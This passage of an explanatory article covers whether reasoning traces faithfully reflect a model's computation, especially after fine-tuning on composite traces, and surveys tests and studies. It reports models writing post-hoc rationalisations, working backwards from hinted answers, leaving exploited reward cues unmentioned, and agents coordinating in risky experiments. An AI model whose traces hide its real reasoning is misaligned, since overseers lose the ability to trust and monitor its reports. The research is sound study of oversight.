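# Chain-of-thought faithfulness after training on reasoning traces that no single process produced

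## Reasoning traces, fine-tuning and the question of faithfulness

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives an answer. Models write traces largely because developers train them on big collections of worked reasoning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the practice, calls this training "a crucial foundation" for the reasoning abilities of current models.

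The reasoning traces used for fine-tuning often did not come from a single run of a model. A developer may join pieces from separate prompts, ask a model to write reasoning towards an answer it has already seen, or edit the text afterwards. The result reads like a record of someone working through a problem, although nobody worked through it that way. A model trained on such text learns to write similar text, but it may not learn to reason in the way the text describes.

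Faithfulness matters in practice because people read traces as evidence. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of traces in grade-school mathematics, cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators read the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents and reported that the agents had coordinated and recruited one another into risky experiments. Such evidence is reliable only to the extent that the text reflects what the model computed. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, states that traces are "not guaranteed to be faithful to their underlying decision-making process".

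### How written steps carry a computation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers. One pass gives a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the layers again on the longer text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define this as a recursion. In simplified notation, if F(w) is the token that the model gives for a text w, then

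w₀ = w, and wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ · F(wᵢ₋₁),

where the dot means "followed by". Whatever the model has written so far is therefore part of the input to its next pass.

Writing down intermediate results helps a model with any problem that has to be solved in stages. A single pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can chain only a limited number of operations that each depend on the one before. Writing a result down gives the model another full pass that starts from that result. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the network's depth limits the number of serial computations when there is no trace, and writing T steps raises the limit to T. An earlier theoretical paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), compares each written token to "a kind of recurrent state", meaning a memory that the model writes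 to and then reads. For example, a model computing 17 × 24 can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then read both results when it adds them.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) tested whether models use the numbers they write. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on multiplication and on a path-finding puzzle. When trained to answer directly, the model had difficulty multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger products. When trained to write the steps, it was nearly perfect at multiplication. The researchers then overwrote single numbers inside the traces. In the product 8,493 × 7, they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59,471, as the altered carry implies, instead of 59,451. In another problem, they changed a carry while the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1, and the result of that step stayed the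 same. The model had apparently copied the number across without using the digits it had just written. These experiments measured causal dependence, the degree to which changing the trace changes the answer, and found strong dependence in some cases and none in others within one narrowly trained model.

Tokens can also support a computation that they do not describe. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), models that produced a row of meaningless dots before answering did as well on certain tasks as models that wrote out a chain of thought. The dots gave the layers more positions in which to compute. So a trace may improve the answer, and even be necessary for it, without describing how the model got there.

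### What supervised fine-tuning scores

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to raise the probability it gives to each next token of a fixed target text. Let x be the prompt and y the target, usually a trace followed by an answer. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, yₜ for the token at position t, and y₍<t₎ for all the target tokens before it. A target token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum, and one to which it gives 0.5 adds about 0.7. The model writes nothing of its own during this training. The software feeds it the target text and reads off the probabilities.

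The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the target y, not on how the model computed them or how y was produced. Two models that assign the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one multiplies and the other has only learned which numerals tend to come next. Likewise, two targets with the same words are the same training data, even if a model reasoned its way through one and a script assembled the other.

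The formula also does not depend on whether the target is correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models improved at mathematics and code after training on traces from more capable models, even though every trace ended in a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the traces helped because they resembled text the trained models would have written themselves, and because many of the steps were sound. They measured accuracy, so the result does not show whether the improved models' own traces were faithful.

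The model that supplies the target traces is called the teacher, the model that learns from them is the student, and the traces themselves are demonstration traces. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) outlines the standard arrangement, in which a large teacher generates traces and answers and a smaller student trains on them. A model can also be its own teacher. STaR, a 2022 method, samples traces from a model, keeps those that reach the correct answer and fine-tunes the same model on them.

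Reinforcement learning on final answers gives the model no trace to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained this way. For each question, the model sampled 16 responses. Simple rules scored the final answer and the format, and each update favoured the responses that scored above their group's average. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The word "wait", almost absent from its early traces, became frequent late in training. Such text is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained sampled it under the prompt it will face in use. The reward does not check the model's computation either, so on-policy text is not guaranteed to be faithful. But R1-Zero's "wait" came from its own processing of the problem and the text so far, whereas a "wait" in a fine-tuning target can come from any source.

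Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace accurately reports the computation that led the model emitting it to its answer. A trace could therefore be an accurate report of the teacher's computation but not of the student's. Faithfulness is also distinct from trace validity, which is whether the written steps are correct. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. A trace can also be valid but unfaithful, since "17 × 4 = 68" is correct whatever the model did. A model might, for example, settle on an answer first and then write correct steps towards it as a post-hoc rationalisation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts such traces with those that the model uses in its computation. Distinguishing the two requires tests that go beyond reading the text.

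### How developers make composite traces

A composite trace is a demonstration trace that no single model wrote in one uninterrupted run under the prompt the student will see. Developers create composite traces in several ways, which they often combine.

- The writer sees the answer. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, trained a generator that takes a question together with a stronger model's answer and writes reasoning that ends there. The motive was that some companies now return only an answer or a short summary and keep the full trace hidden.
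- Parts come from several prompts. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, wanted to teach models to correct themselves. They took wrong solutions that the student model had sampled, placed after each one a verification that recognised the mistake, and closed with a correct solution. Their traces contain between one and four attempts.
- The developer removes instructions. For part of the data behind its R1 model, DeepSeek-AI asked the writing model for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that works out what the user needs. The sample training examples in *DeepSeek-R1* contain only a question and a response. A student trained on them meets the style without the request that caused it.
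- A filter removes traces by outcome. In rejection sampling, the developer samples many traces and keeps those that pass a test, usually a correct final answer. DeepSeek-AI collected about 600,000 reasoning examples in this way, and also threw out traces that mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs.
- Someone edits the text later. To prepare R1's first round of fine-tuning, human annotators turned R1-Zero's traces into a more natural conversational style, and a language model then rewrote further traces to match. One effect was on pronouns. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek-AI itself cautions that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may win more trust from users than they deserve.
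- Another model is the author. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six smaller models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. Public datasets such as s1K and OpenThoughts, which *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists among the standard sources, also consist of traces that a reasoning model generated.

Filtered traces and traces written by a different model fit the definition slightly less well than the other cases. Filtering changes which traces the student sees but not the traces themselves, and a teacher may well write its trace in one run under the student's own prompt. Both belong with the rest because something outside the student's computation, either an answer check or a different network, helped determine what the student would imitate.

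A reader can rarely recover any of this from the finished text. When Wang asked a separate model to estimate how likely each trace was to be genuine, real traces scored 0.66 on average and generated ones 0.68. Students trained on the generated traces also scored 3.7 and 7.1 percentage points higher on two coding benchmarks than students trained on the answering model's own traces. That comparison rests on one training run per condition, and Wang is promoting a data service built on the method. It measured coding accuracy, not whether the students' traces were faithful, but it explains why developers would keep making such data. A reader who wants to know how a trace was produced needs its provenance, a record of who or what wrote each part, under which prompt and with what information.

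### A trace for 17 × 24

Suppose that a developer wants a student that catches its own mistakes, and asks a model for 17 × 24 several times. One sample takes 17 × 4 as 58 and arrives at 398. Another arrives at 408. A script compares both with an answer key, puts the wrong sample first and the right one second, and joins them with a stock phrase:

> 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58. 340 + 58 = 398. Wait, let me check. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408.

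The text reads as if the model made a mistake, doubted it, then checked and corrected it. No run of the model contained that sequence. The first sample stopped at 398 with no sign of doubt, and the second never had 398 in its input. The "Wait" is there because 398 didn't match the answer key, not because the model had checked its work.

The example is simpler than real datasets, but they contain the same elements. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a list of set phrases, including "There is a mistake," to mark where a correction begins in its data. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gave two OpenAI models a problem and a pupil's incorrect solution, and told them to find the first error and continue from there to the right answer. The corrections in *S²R* are somewhat better grounded in actual checking,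 since a model examined each attempt and wrote the verification, though under a separate prompt. A filter then discarded invalid verifications.

At the position after "398." in the joined text, the loss falls as the student gives "Wait" a higher probability. The student's input includes the question and the faulty working but not the key. The student could lower the loss by multiplying 17 by 4 again and detecting that 58 is wrong. If every trace in the dataset has this shape, it could also lower the loss by learning that "Wait" always follows the first total.

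The plain loss also trains the student to write "58". Ma and colleagues avoid this with a mask that gives a weight of 0 to the failed attempts in the target and 1 to the verifications and the final correct solution. The student is then not trained to reproduce the error, but it is still trained at full weight to write the words that announce one. The mask adds no information about why those words are there.

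When the student model later works on a new problem without a script or answer key, it may write a first total and then "Wait, let me check." It may have detected a mismatch, or it may be writing the phrase that usually comes at this point before giving the answer it would have given anyway. It may also write "Wait" purely out of habit but then really recalculate, because the extra tokens give it further passes over the problem. A reader sees the same words in all three cases.

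## What a trace can be faithful to, and how that is tested

A trace for 17 × 24 that ends "340 + 68 = 408" can be accurate in four senses, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

A trace has accurate provenance if its text came about the way it appears to have. The joined trace with its "Wait, let me check" fails this test, and a trace that R1-Zero sampled in a single run passes.

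Trace validity depends only on the steps in the trace. A reader can use a calculator to show that "17 × 4 = 58" is invalid without knowing anything about the model.

An answer causally depends on the trace if changing the trace changes the answer. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the 68 with 58. If the model now answers 398, its answer depends on the trace. If it still answers 408, the answer does not depend on that number, though it may depend on others.

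Faithfulness depends on whether a trace matches the computation of the model that wrote it. A student's trace therefore has to match the student's computation, not the teacher's. The trace is faithful if the model that wrote it reached 408 using 340 and 68 as intermediate results.

In practice, a trace can have one of these properties without the others. A post-hoc rationalisation can consist entirely of valid steps. A model that computes 17 × 4 as 58, writes that down and adds it to 340 produces a trace that is invalid but faithful. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, rows of dots improved answers, so the answers depended causally on the dots, but the dots described no computation and so could not be faithful to one. A model might also add 340 and 68 within its layers and only then write out the steps. Deleting those steps would leave the answer unchanged, even though they describe the computation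 correctly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

### Can a script become true?

The remaining combination, a trace with an artificial origin that is nevertheless faithful, matters most for composite traces. Long addition is the clearest case for it. For *Show Your Work* (2021), researchers fine-tuned models on 100,000 addition problems whose targets contained the intermediate steps of the schoolbook method. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) uses a similar format. Its working for 396 + 262 amounts to this, in simpler notation:

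> 6 + 2 + 0 = 8, write 8, carry 0.
> 9 + 6 + 0 = 15, write 5, carry 1.
> 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, write 6, carry 0.

*Show Your Work* trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits. Models trained with the intermediate steps could solve these problems if they were large enough, while models trained only on questions and answers failed even at a billion parameters. On sums with nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the answer-only models failed completely, while the models trained with steps improved with size. The researchers measured accuracy, not faithfulness.

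No model had ever done the working in these targets, so their origin is as artificial as that of the joined trace for 17 × 24. But when the student reaches the third line, the digits 3 and 2 are in the question and the carried 1 is in the line above. To give "6" a high probability, the student must somehow combine the three, and the easiest place to find the carry is the text. A student that reads the carry there and adds it is doing what the text describes. The script is then a true account of the student's computation, even though it didn't describe anyone's computation when the programmer wrote it. Zhu and colleagues found that an altered carry passed into the product, which is evidence that a trained model can use written digits in this way.

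The counter-argument is that the loss does not depend on how the student computes its probabilities, so any internal method that produces the same probabilities gets the same loss. The student could recompute the carry from the original digits, recognise a sum it has seen before, or find the total by some other method and write lines that agree with it.

Two experiments give some support to this. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained transformers on digit-by-digit addition and mapped their accuracy across pairs of numbers. The models succeeded where every step of the working had appeared in training and failed elsewhere. The paper concluded that the models recite steps they have seen and have not learned the rule. That is a good reason to doubt that the student learned addition in general, but a weaker reason to doubt that its trace is faithful. A student that looks up 3 + 2 + 1 in memory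 and passes on the 6 still computes through the written digits, even though the trace leaves out how it obtained each one.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to add four numbers. It needed about 60,000 training iterations without written steps, 10,000 with targets that split the numbers by place value, and 1,000 with targets that also gave the total for each place. The written steps sped up learning, but neither format produced the standard algorithm's progression from the ones digit upwards. Both formats began with the hundreds, so the targets did not follow that order either.

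### How one model adds 36 and 59

Both arguments are compatible with the same text, so choosing between them requires some evidence of what happens inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They decomposed this activity into features, which are signals whose meaning they could infer from the texts that trigger them. They then graphed how features influence one another and the output, and checked the graphs by suppressing features and observing what changed.

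When the model had to give 36 + 59 directly, it used parallel paths. One path estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another used only the last digits to find, as if in a table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens.

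Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through whatever parameter changes improved its answers, so nothing in training forces its explanations to match how it adds.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn to describe a procedure without learning the procedure itself. The evidence is limited, though, because the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the words about carrying played no part in producing 95. If the model had written the carry first, the carry would have been in its input when it chose the tens digit.

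The same paper also covers text that comes before an answer. In one example the model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the prompt mentioned that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from the 4. It divided by 5 to get 0.8 and wrote that as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the trace changed to reach the new one. With √64 in place of the cosine, the model computed 8 whatever answer the prompt suggested. In the cosine example the final 4 follows from the written 0.8, so editing the 0.8 might well change the answer. The trace would then look faithful on a test of causal dependence, even though the 0.8 came from the hint.

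The model could compute the square root of 64 but, as far as the researchers could tell, could not compute the cosine. This suggests that the dispute can be settled by finding out which ways of reaching the answer are available to the student. If the student cannot compute the answer in a single pass through its layers and the prompt does not reveal it, a student that solves new problems is probably using the text to work them out. If the student can reach the answer without the text, the text can be whatever the training data rewarded. The evidence for this is still thin. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try and that it studies a simplified stand-in for the model. They also say that they chose examples where the method worked.

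### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Most studies of faithfulness infer the model's computation from its behaviour, without analysing circuits. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three failures such a study might look for. The trace may be a post-hoc rationalisation, it may be scaffolding (text that the model needs for its computation but that does not describe it), or it may carry hidden information in its choice of words. They note that no single test detects all three.

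The older tests come from Lanham and colleagues, who mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 sampled traces per question. The traces averaged about four sentences, which is short by current standards.

The early answering test checks for rationalisation. The experimenters cut each trace after every sentence, starting with no trace, and asked for the answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer with most of the trace missing, the missing part probably did not determine it. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The size of the effect had little to do with whether traces improved accuracy. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the trace more than answers to any other task except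 algebra, yet the trace raised accuracy on them by only one percentage point.

In the inserted-mistakes test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include an error, and the original model continued from there. One problem asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned at least one and that 24% of those owned at least four. The inserted mistake changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its original trace had led to 7.2%. Results by task largely matched those for early answering.

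A third test replaced the whole trace with rows of dots to check whether the extra tokens alone explain part of the benefit of reasoning. Accuracy did not rise above the level without a trace, which rules out this explanation for one model on these tasks. It does not rule it out in general, since dots did help in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*.

Lastly, a separate model reworded the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the new wording. Rewording should have destroyed any code in the traces' phrasing, but accuracy stayed nearly the same.

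Early answering and inserted mistakes test whether a model's answer depends causally on its trace. Lanham and colleagues treat such dependence as a sign of faithfulness, and by that measure their best-known result is discouraging. On seven of the eight tasks, seeing the trace changed the answer less often for a model with 175 billion parameters than for one with 13 billion. Larger models also depended less on their traces when doing sums, and every model depended on them less when the sums were easier. The researchers also mention a more innocent explanation, which is that a model depends less on the trace when it can solve the problem without it. The trace may still correctly describe how the model reached its answer.

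Later work supports some caution about the proxy. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stay the same with and without a trace mostly on questions where the model starts with a strong belief, while unfaithful traces are more common where its belief is weak. The trend with size also depends on the test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed small edits to an input that were meant to change their own prediction, and the edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Because this tests explanations rather than traces before an answer, the two results do not contradict each other, but they make it hard to say that larger models are simply less faithful.

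### When the experimenter writes part of the trace

Like a composite trace, an edited trace has more than one author. The model wrote the beginning, someone else wrote the middle, and the model continues as though it had written everything. The only difference is that the model reads the edited trace instead of training on it. If an inserted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have read the trace carefully and corrected the mistake. These explanations imply opposite conclusions about whether the answer causally depends on the trace, and the final answer alone can't distinguish them.

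The problem is serious for models trained to produce long traces, because they correct a great deal. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They took 600 competition mathematics problems that every model could solve, along with 231 science and 326 logic problems. They interrupted each model's trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

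- a correct next step written by another model
- a rewording of the whole trace so far
- random characters scattered through a step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- an incorrect step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about something else

The model then continued eight times from each edited trace. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly all problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well, and early edits did more damage than late ones. The edited traces still affected what the models wrote, which a test that checked only whether the answer changed would mostly miss. For example, after the Wikipedia paragraph, which was about slavery and the American Civil War, one model wrote "Wait", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number, and returned to the problem.

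Expressions of doubt made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces. They became more frequent right after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. They increased somewhat even when the inserted steps were correct ones from another model. In one example, the model wrote "Wait", checked the inserted step and found nothing wrong with it. So "Wait" does not reliably indicate an error, and may partly be a reaction to text that does not look like the model's own.

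On logic problems, the researchers also added "Wait" after the edits. When the edit was an unrelated line of reasoning 10% of the way into the trace, this raised the share of problems solved by about 20 percentage points. For the other edits at that point, the gain was about 3 points or less. The experimenters had typed the word, so it did not report any doubt on the model's part, but it still led to useful reasoning. A student model that writes "Wait" from habit could benefit in the same way.

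Contrary to Lanham and colleagues' result, rewording lowered accuracy, and did so more consistently than any of the other six edits. Davies and Bearman describe such a fall as a sign that the exact wording contributed to the answer in a way a reader cannot see. von Recum and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the rewriting model removed hedges and self-corrections, and the original model continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt before the edit point fell to about 7%. For several models the traces also became about 60% shorter. The wording therefore mattered because of phrases a reader can see, rather than a hidden code.

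When one model continued another's trace, accuracy depended mainly on which model was continuing. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest tested, solved 97% of problems from traces begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model solved 67% from traces begun by QwQ-32B and 65% from its own. These accuracy figures show how well a model copes with text it did not write, but they don't measure whether the text it adds is faithful.

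### Cues that the trace leaves out

Another kind of test changes the question instead of the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions.

1. The model answers the question as it stands.
2. It answers again with a cue in the prompt that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. If the answer has moved to that option, the experimenter counts the cue as having influenced it.
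4. For those cases only, another model reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the cue.

The design follows a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, the study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed 25% of the cues that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39%. When reinforcement learning had led a model to exploit cues for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

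Young's own rates are higher, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The overall rate across all 10,276 influenced answers is 69.7%. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference could come from more explicit cues, an update to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as disclosure. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained very little of the variation between models.

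The measured rate of disclosure depends considerably on the standard used. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways. A search for set phrases gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three models to judge the unclear cases gave 82.6%. A single stricter judge, asked whether the trace relied on the cue rather than merely mentioning it, gave 69.7%. The ranking of the models also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel method and seventh under the strict judge. The gap between methods varied widely by type of cue.

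| Cue in the prompt | Disclosed, strict judge | Disclosed, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

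Almost every trace mentioned the professor. The disagreement is over whether the professor's opinion was a reason for the answer or just a passing remark.

The trace can also differ from the final answer the user sees. *Lie to Me* used a rough keyword count and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

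The cue test is most informative when a trace fails it. If the cue changed the answer but the trace gives other reasons, it is hard to call the trace faithful. However, a few answers may have moved to the suggested option by chance, and those would also count as failures. A pass shows much less, because the trace only has to mention the one influence that the experimenter planted, and its other steps could still be unrelated to what the model computed.

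### Pairs of questions with opposite answers

Planted cues are artificial, so they may show only how models behave under manipulation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They put 4,834 pairs to 15 models, asking each question ten times.

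A few contradictory answers could be plain mistakes, so a pair had to meet three conditions to count as unfaithful. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5% across all questions of that type. It also had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. These conditions are meant to identify cases where the model has a tendency, such as saying no, that its traces never mention and instead explain with other reasons.

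Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in the trace shown it reasoned from the hemispheres of the two places. The same reasoning leads to yes when the question is reversed, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the trace shown for the reversed question, it argued that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other.

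GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.04%, or two pairs, with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens. With 64,000 tokens, its rate was slightly higher. It then answered some questions it had earlier declined for lack of information, and invented reasons for its answers.

A rival explanation is that word order affects which facts the model recalls, and that the trace faithfully reports its reasoning from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out, but they offer as evidence against it that the model's leaning was already partly detectable in its internal activity before the trace began. They say they measure behavioural faithfulness, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation. A very low rate of unfaithfulness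 is therefore weak evidence that traces are faithful, because a model that knows all the facts will answer both questions correctly and pass, however it arrived at the answers.

### Using a trace to predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, see this as a general weakness. Tests that wait for a model to be misled or to reason badly give less and less signal as models improve. They propose to measure what an explanation tells an observer. A model makes a decision, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

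(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy goes from 80% to 84%, the score is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had made the same decision helped the predictors less, even if that model was stronger, which suggests that models have some access to their own criteria. Results were similar when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of user-facing explanations. But about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men, sparing four women, and cited the principle of not intervening, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again sparing the women.

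The test still works on strong models, and it rewards informative explanations, whereas the cue test can only catch omissions. But Mayne and colleagues' score measures whether an explanation predicts decisions, and two different computations can lead to the same decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the one would predict its correct sums, even though it computes them differently. Neither this score nor any other test that looks only at answers could detect that mismatch.

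### What developers report about current models

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking, which is consistently present but lower in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not regularly include faithfulness in its safety reports. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", and its results also suggest lower faithfulness in some scenarios.

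Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading traces, which differs from faithfulness. OpenAI also found that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any trace has greatly expanded, which bears more directly on the argument about scripts. Long addition supported the argument that a script can become true, because the student had few other ways to get the answer. The more a model can do within its layers, the fewer problems require it to compute through what it writes.

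Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning on demonstration traces. A score for the finished model alone, however low, is not enough to determine whether training on those traces made it less faithful.

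## Models trained on traces that do not match the problem

In the long-addition targets, each written carry belonged to the sum in the question, so a student model could lower its loss by using it. A harder test pairs each problem with the trace from a different problem. If the student still learns to solve problems, its trace cannot describe how it solves them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mazes, with traces that a program could check line by line.

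### A search that a program can check

Each problem was a 30 × 30 grid of cells, some of them walls, with a start and a goal. The model read a description of the grid and had to give a plan, a sequence of moves from the start to the goal. A plan counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter route existed.

The demonstration traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell n it computes

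f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps that remain. Here the estimate was the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the smallest f from the open list, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it reads off the path that led there.

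The trace is a log of these operations. With a start at (1, 3) and a goal at (2, 5), it could contain these lines:

> close 1 3 c0 c3
> create 1 4 c1 c2

The first two numbers are the cell's coordinates, the third is g and the fourth is h. The second line adds the cell (1, 4), which is one step from the start and at least two steps from the goal.

Unlike a trace in English, this log has one exact meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a validator, a program that measures a trace's validity but not its faithfulness. It carries out the trace's operations in order on its own open and closed lists, and rejects the trace at the first illegal operation, such as creating a wall cell or closing a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or whose search leads to a different plan from the one the model gives.

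The student models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. They had no earlier training on English text or worked reasoning, so whatever they learned about traces came from the experiment's 500,000 training problems.

### Another maze's trace

The researchers trained some models on mazes and plans alone, and others with the matching A* trace between the maze and the plan. For the swapped condition, they shuffled the traces among the problems. Each maze kept its own plan, but the trace between them recorded a search of an unrelated maze.

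Training used two kinds of maze. Those made with Wilson's algorithm have no loops. Searchformer-style mazes, named after an earlier maze-solving model, have walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid. The tests added other kinds, including depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, and Drunkard's Walk mazes, in which a random walk digs cave-like spaces out of solid wall. The table gives the percentage of correct plans on 1,000 test problems of each kind.

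| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | matching | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | matching | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, the model trained with swapped traces did slightly better than the one trained with matching traces, and both did far better than the one trained without traces. Valid traces came before 97.7% of the matching-trace model's correct plans and 0% of the swapped-trace model's. The largest gap was on Drunkard's Walk mazes, where models trained on Searchformer-style mazes solved 62.1% when trained with matching traces and 95.4% when trained with swapped ones. A second run from different starting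 parameters gave 66.3% and 87.8%.

Valmeekam and colleagues did not examine the students' internal activity, and an invalid trace can still be faithful. But a model that searched as the swapped student's traces describe would start from the wrong cell, pass through walls and end with a plan for some other maze. The student instead gave a correct plan for the right maze more than four times out of five. It must have found those plans in some other way, so its traces were not faithful.

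The experiment therefore proves that a model can learn to describe a process it does not run. It doesn't show how often this happens with the composite traces that developers use, because those traces concern the right problem and the model has some reason to use them.

### What an irrelevant trace might contribute

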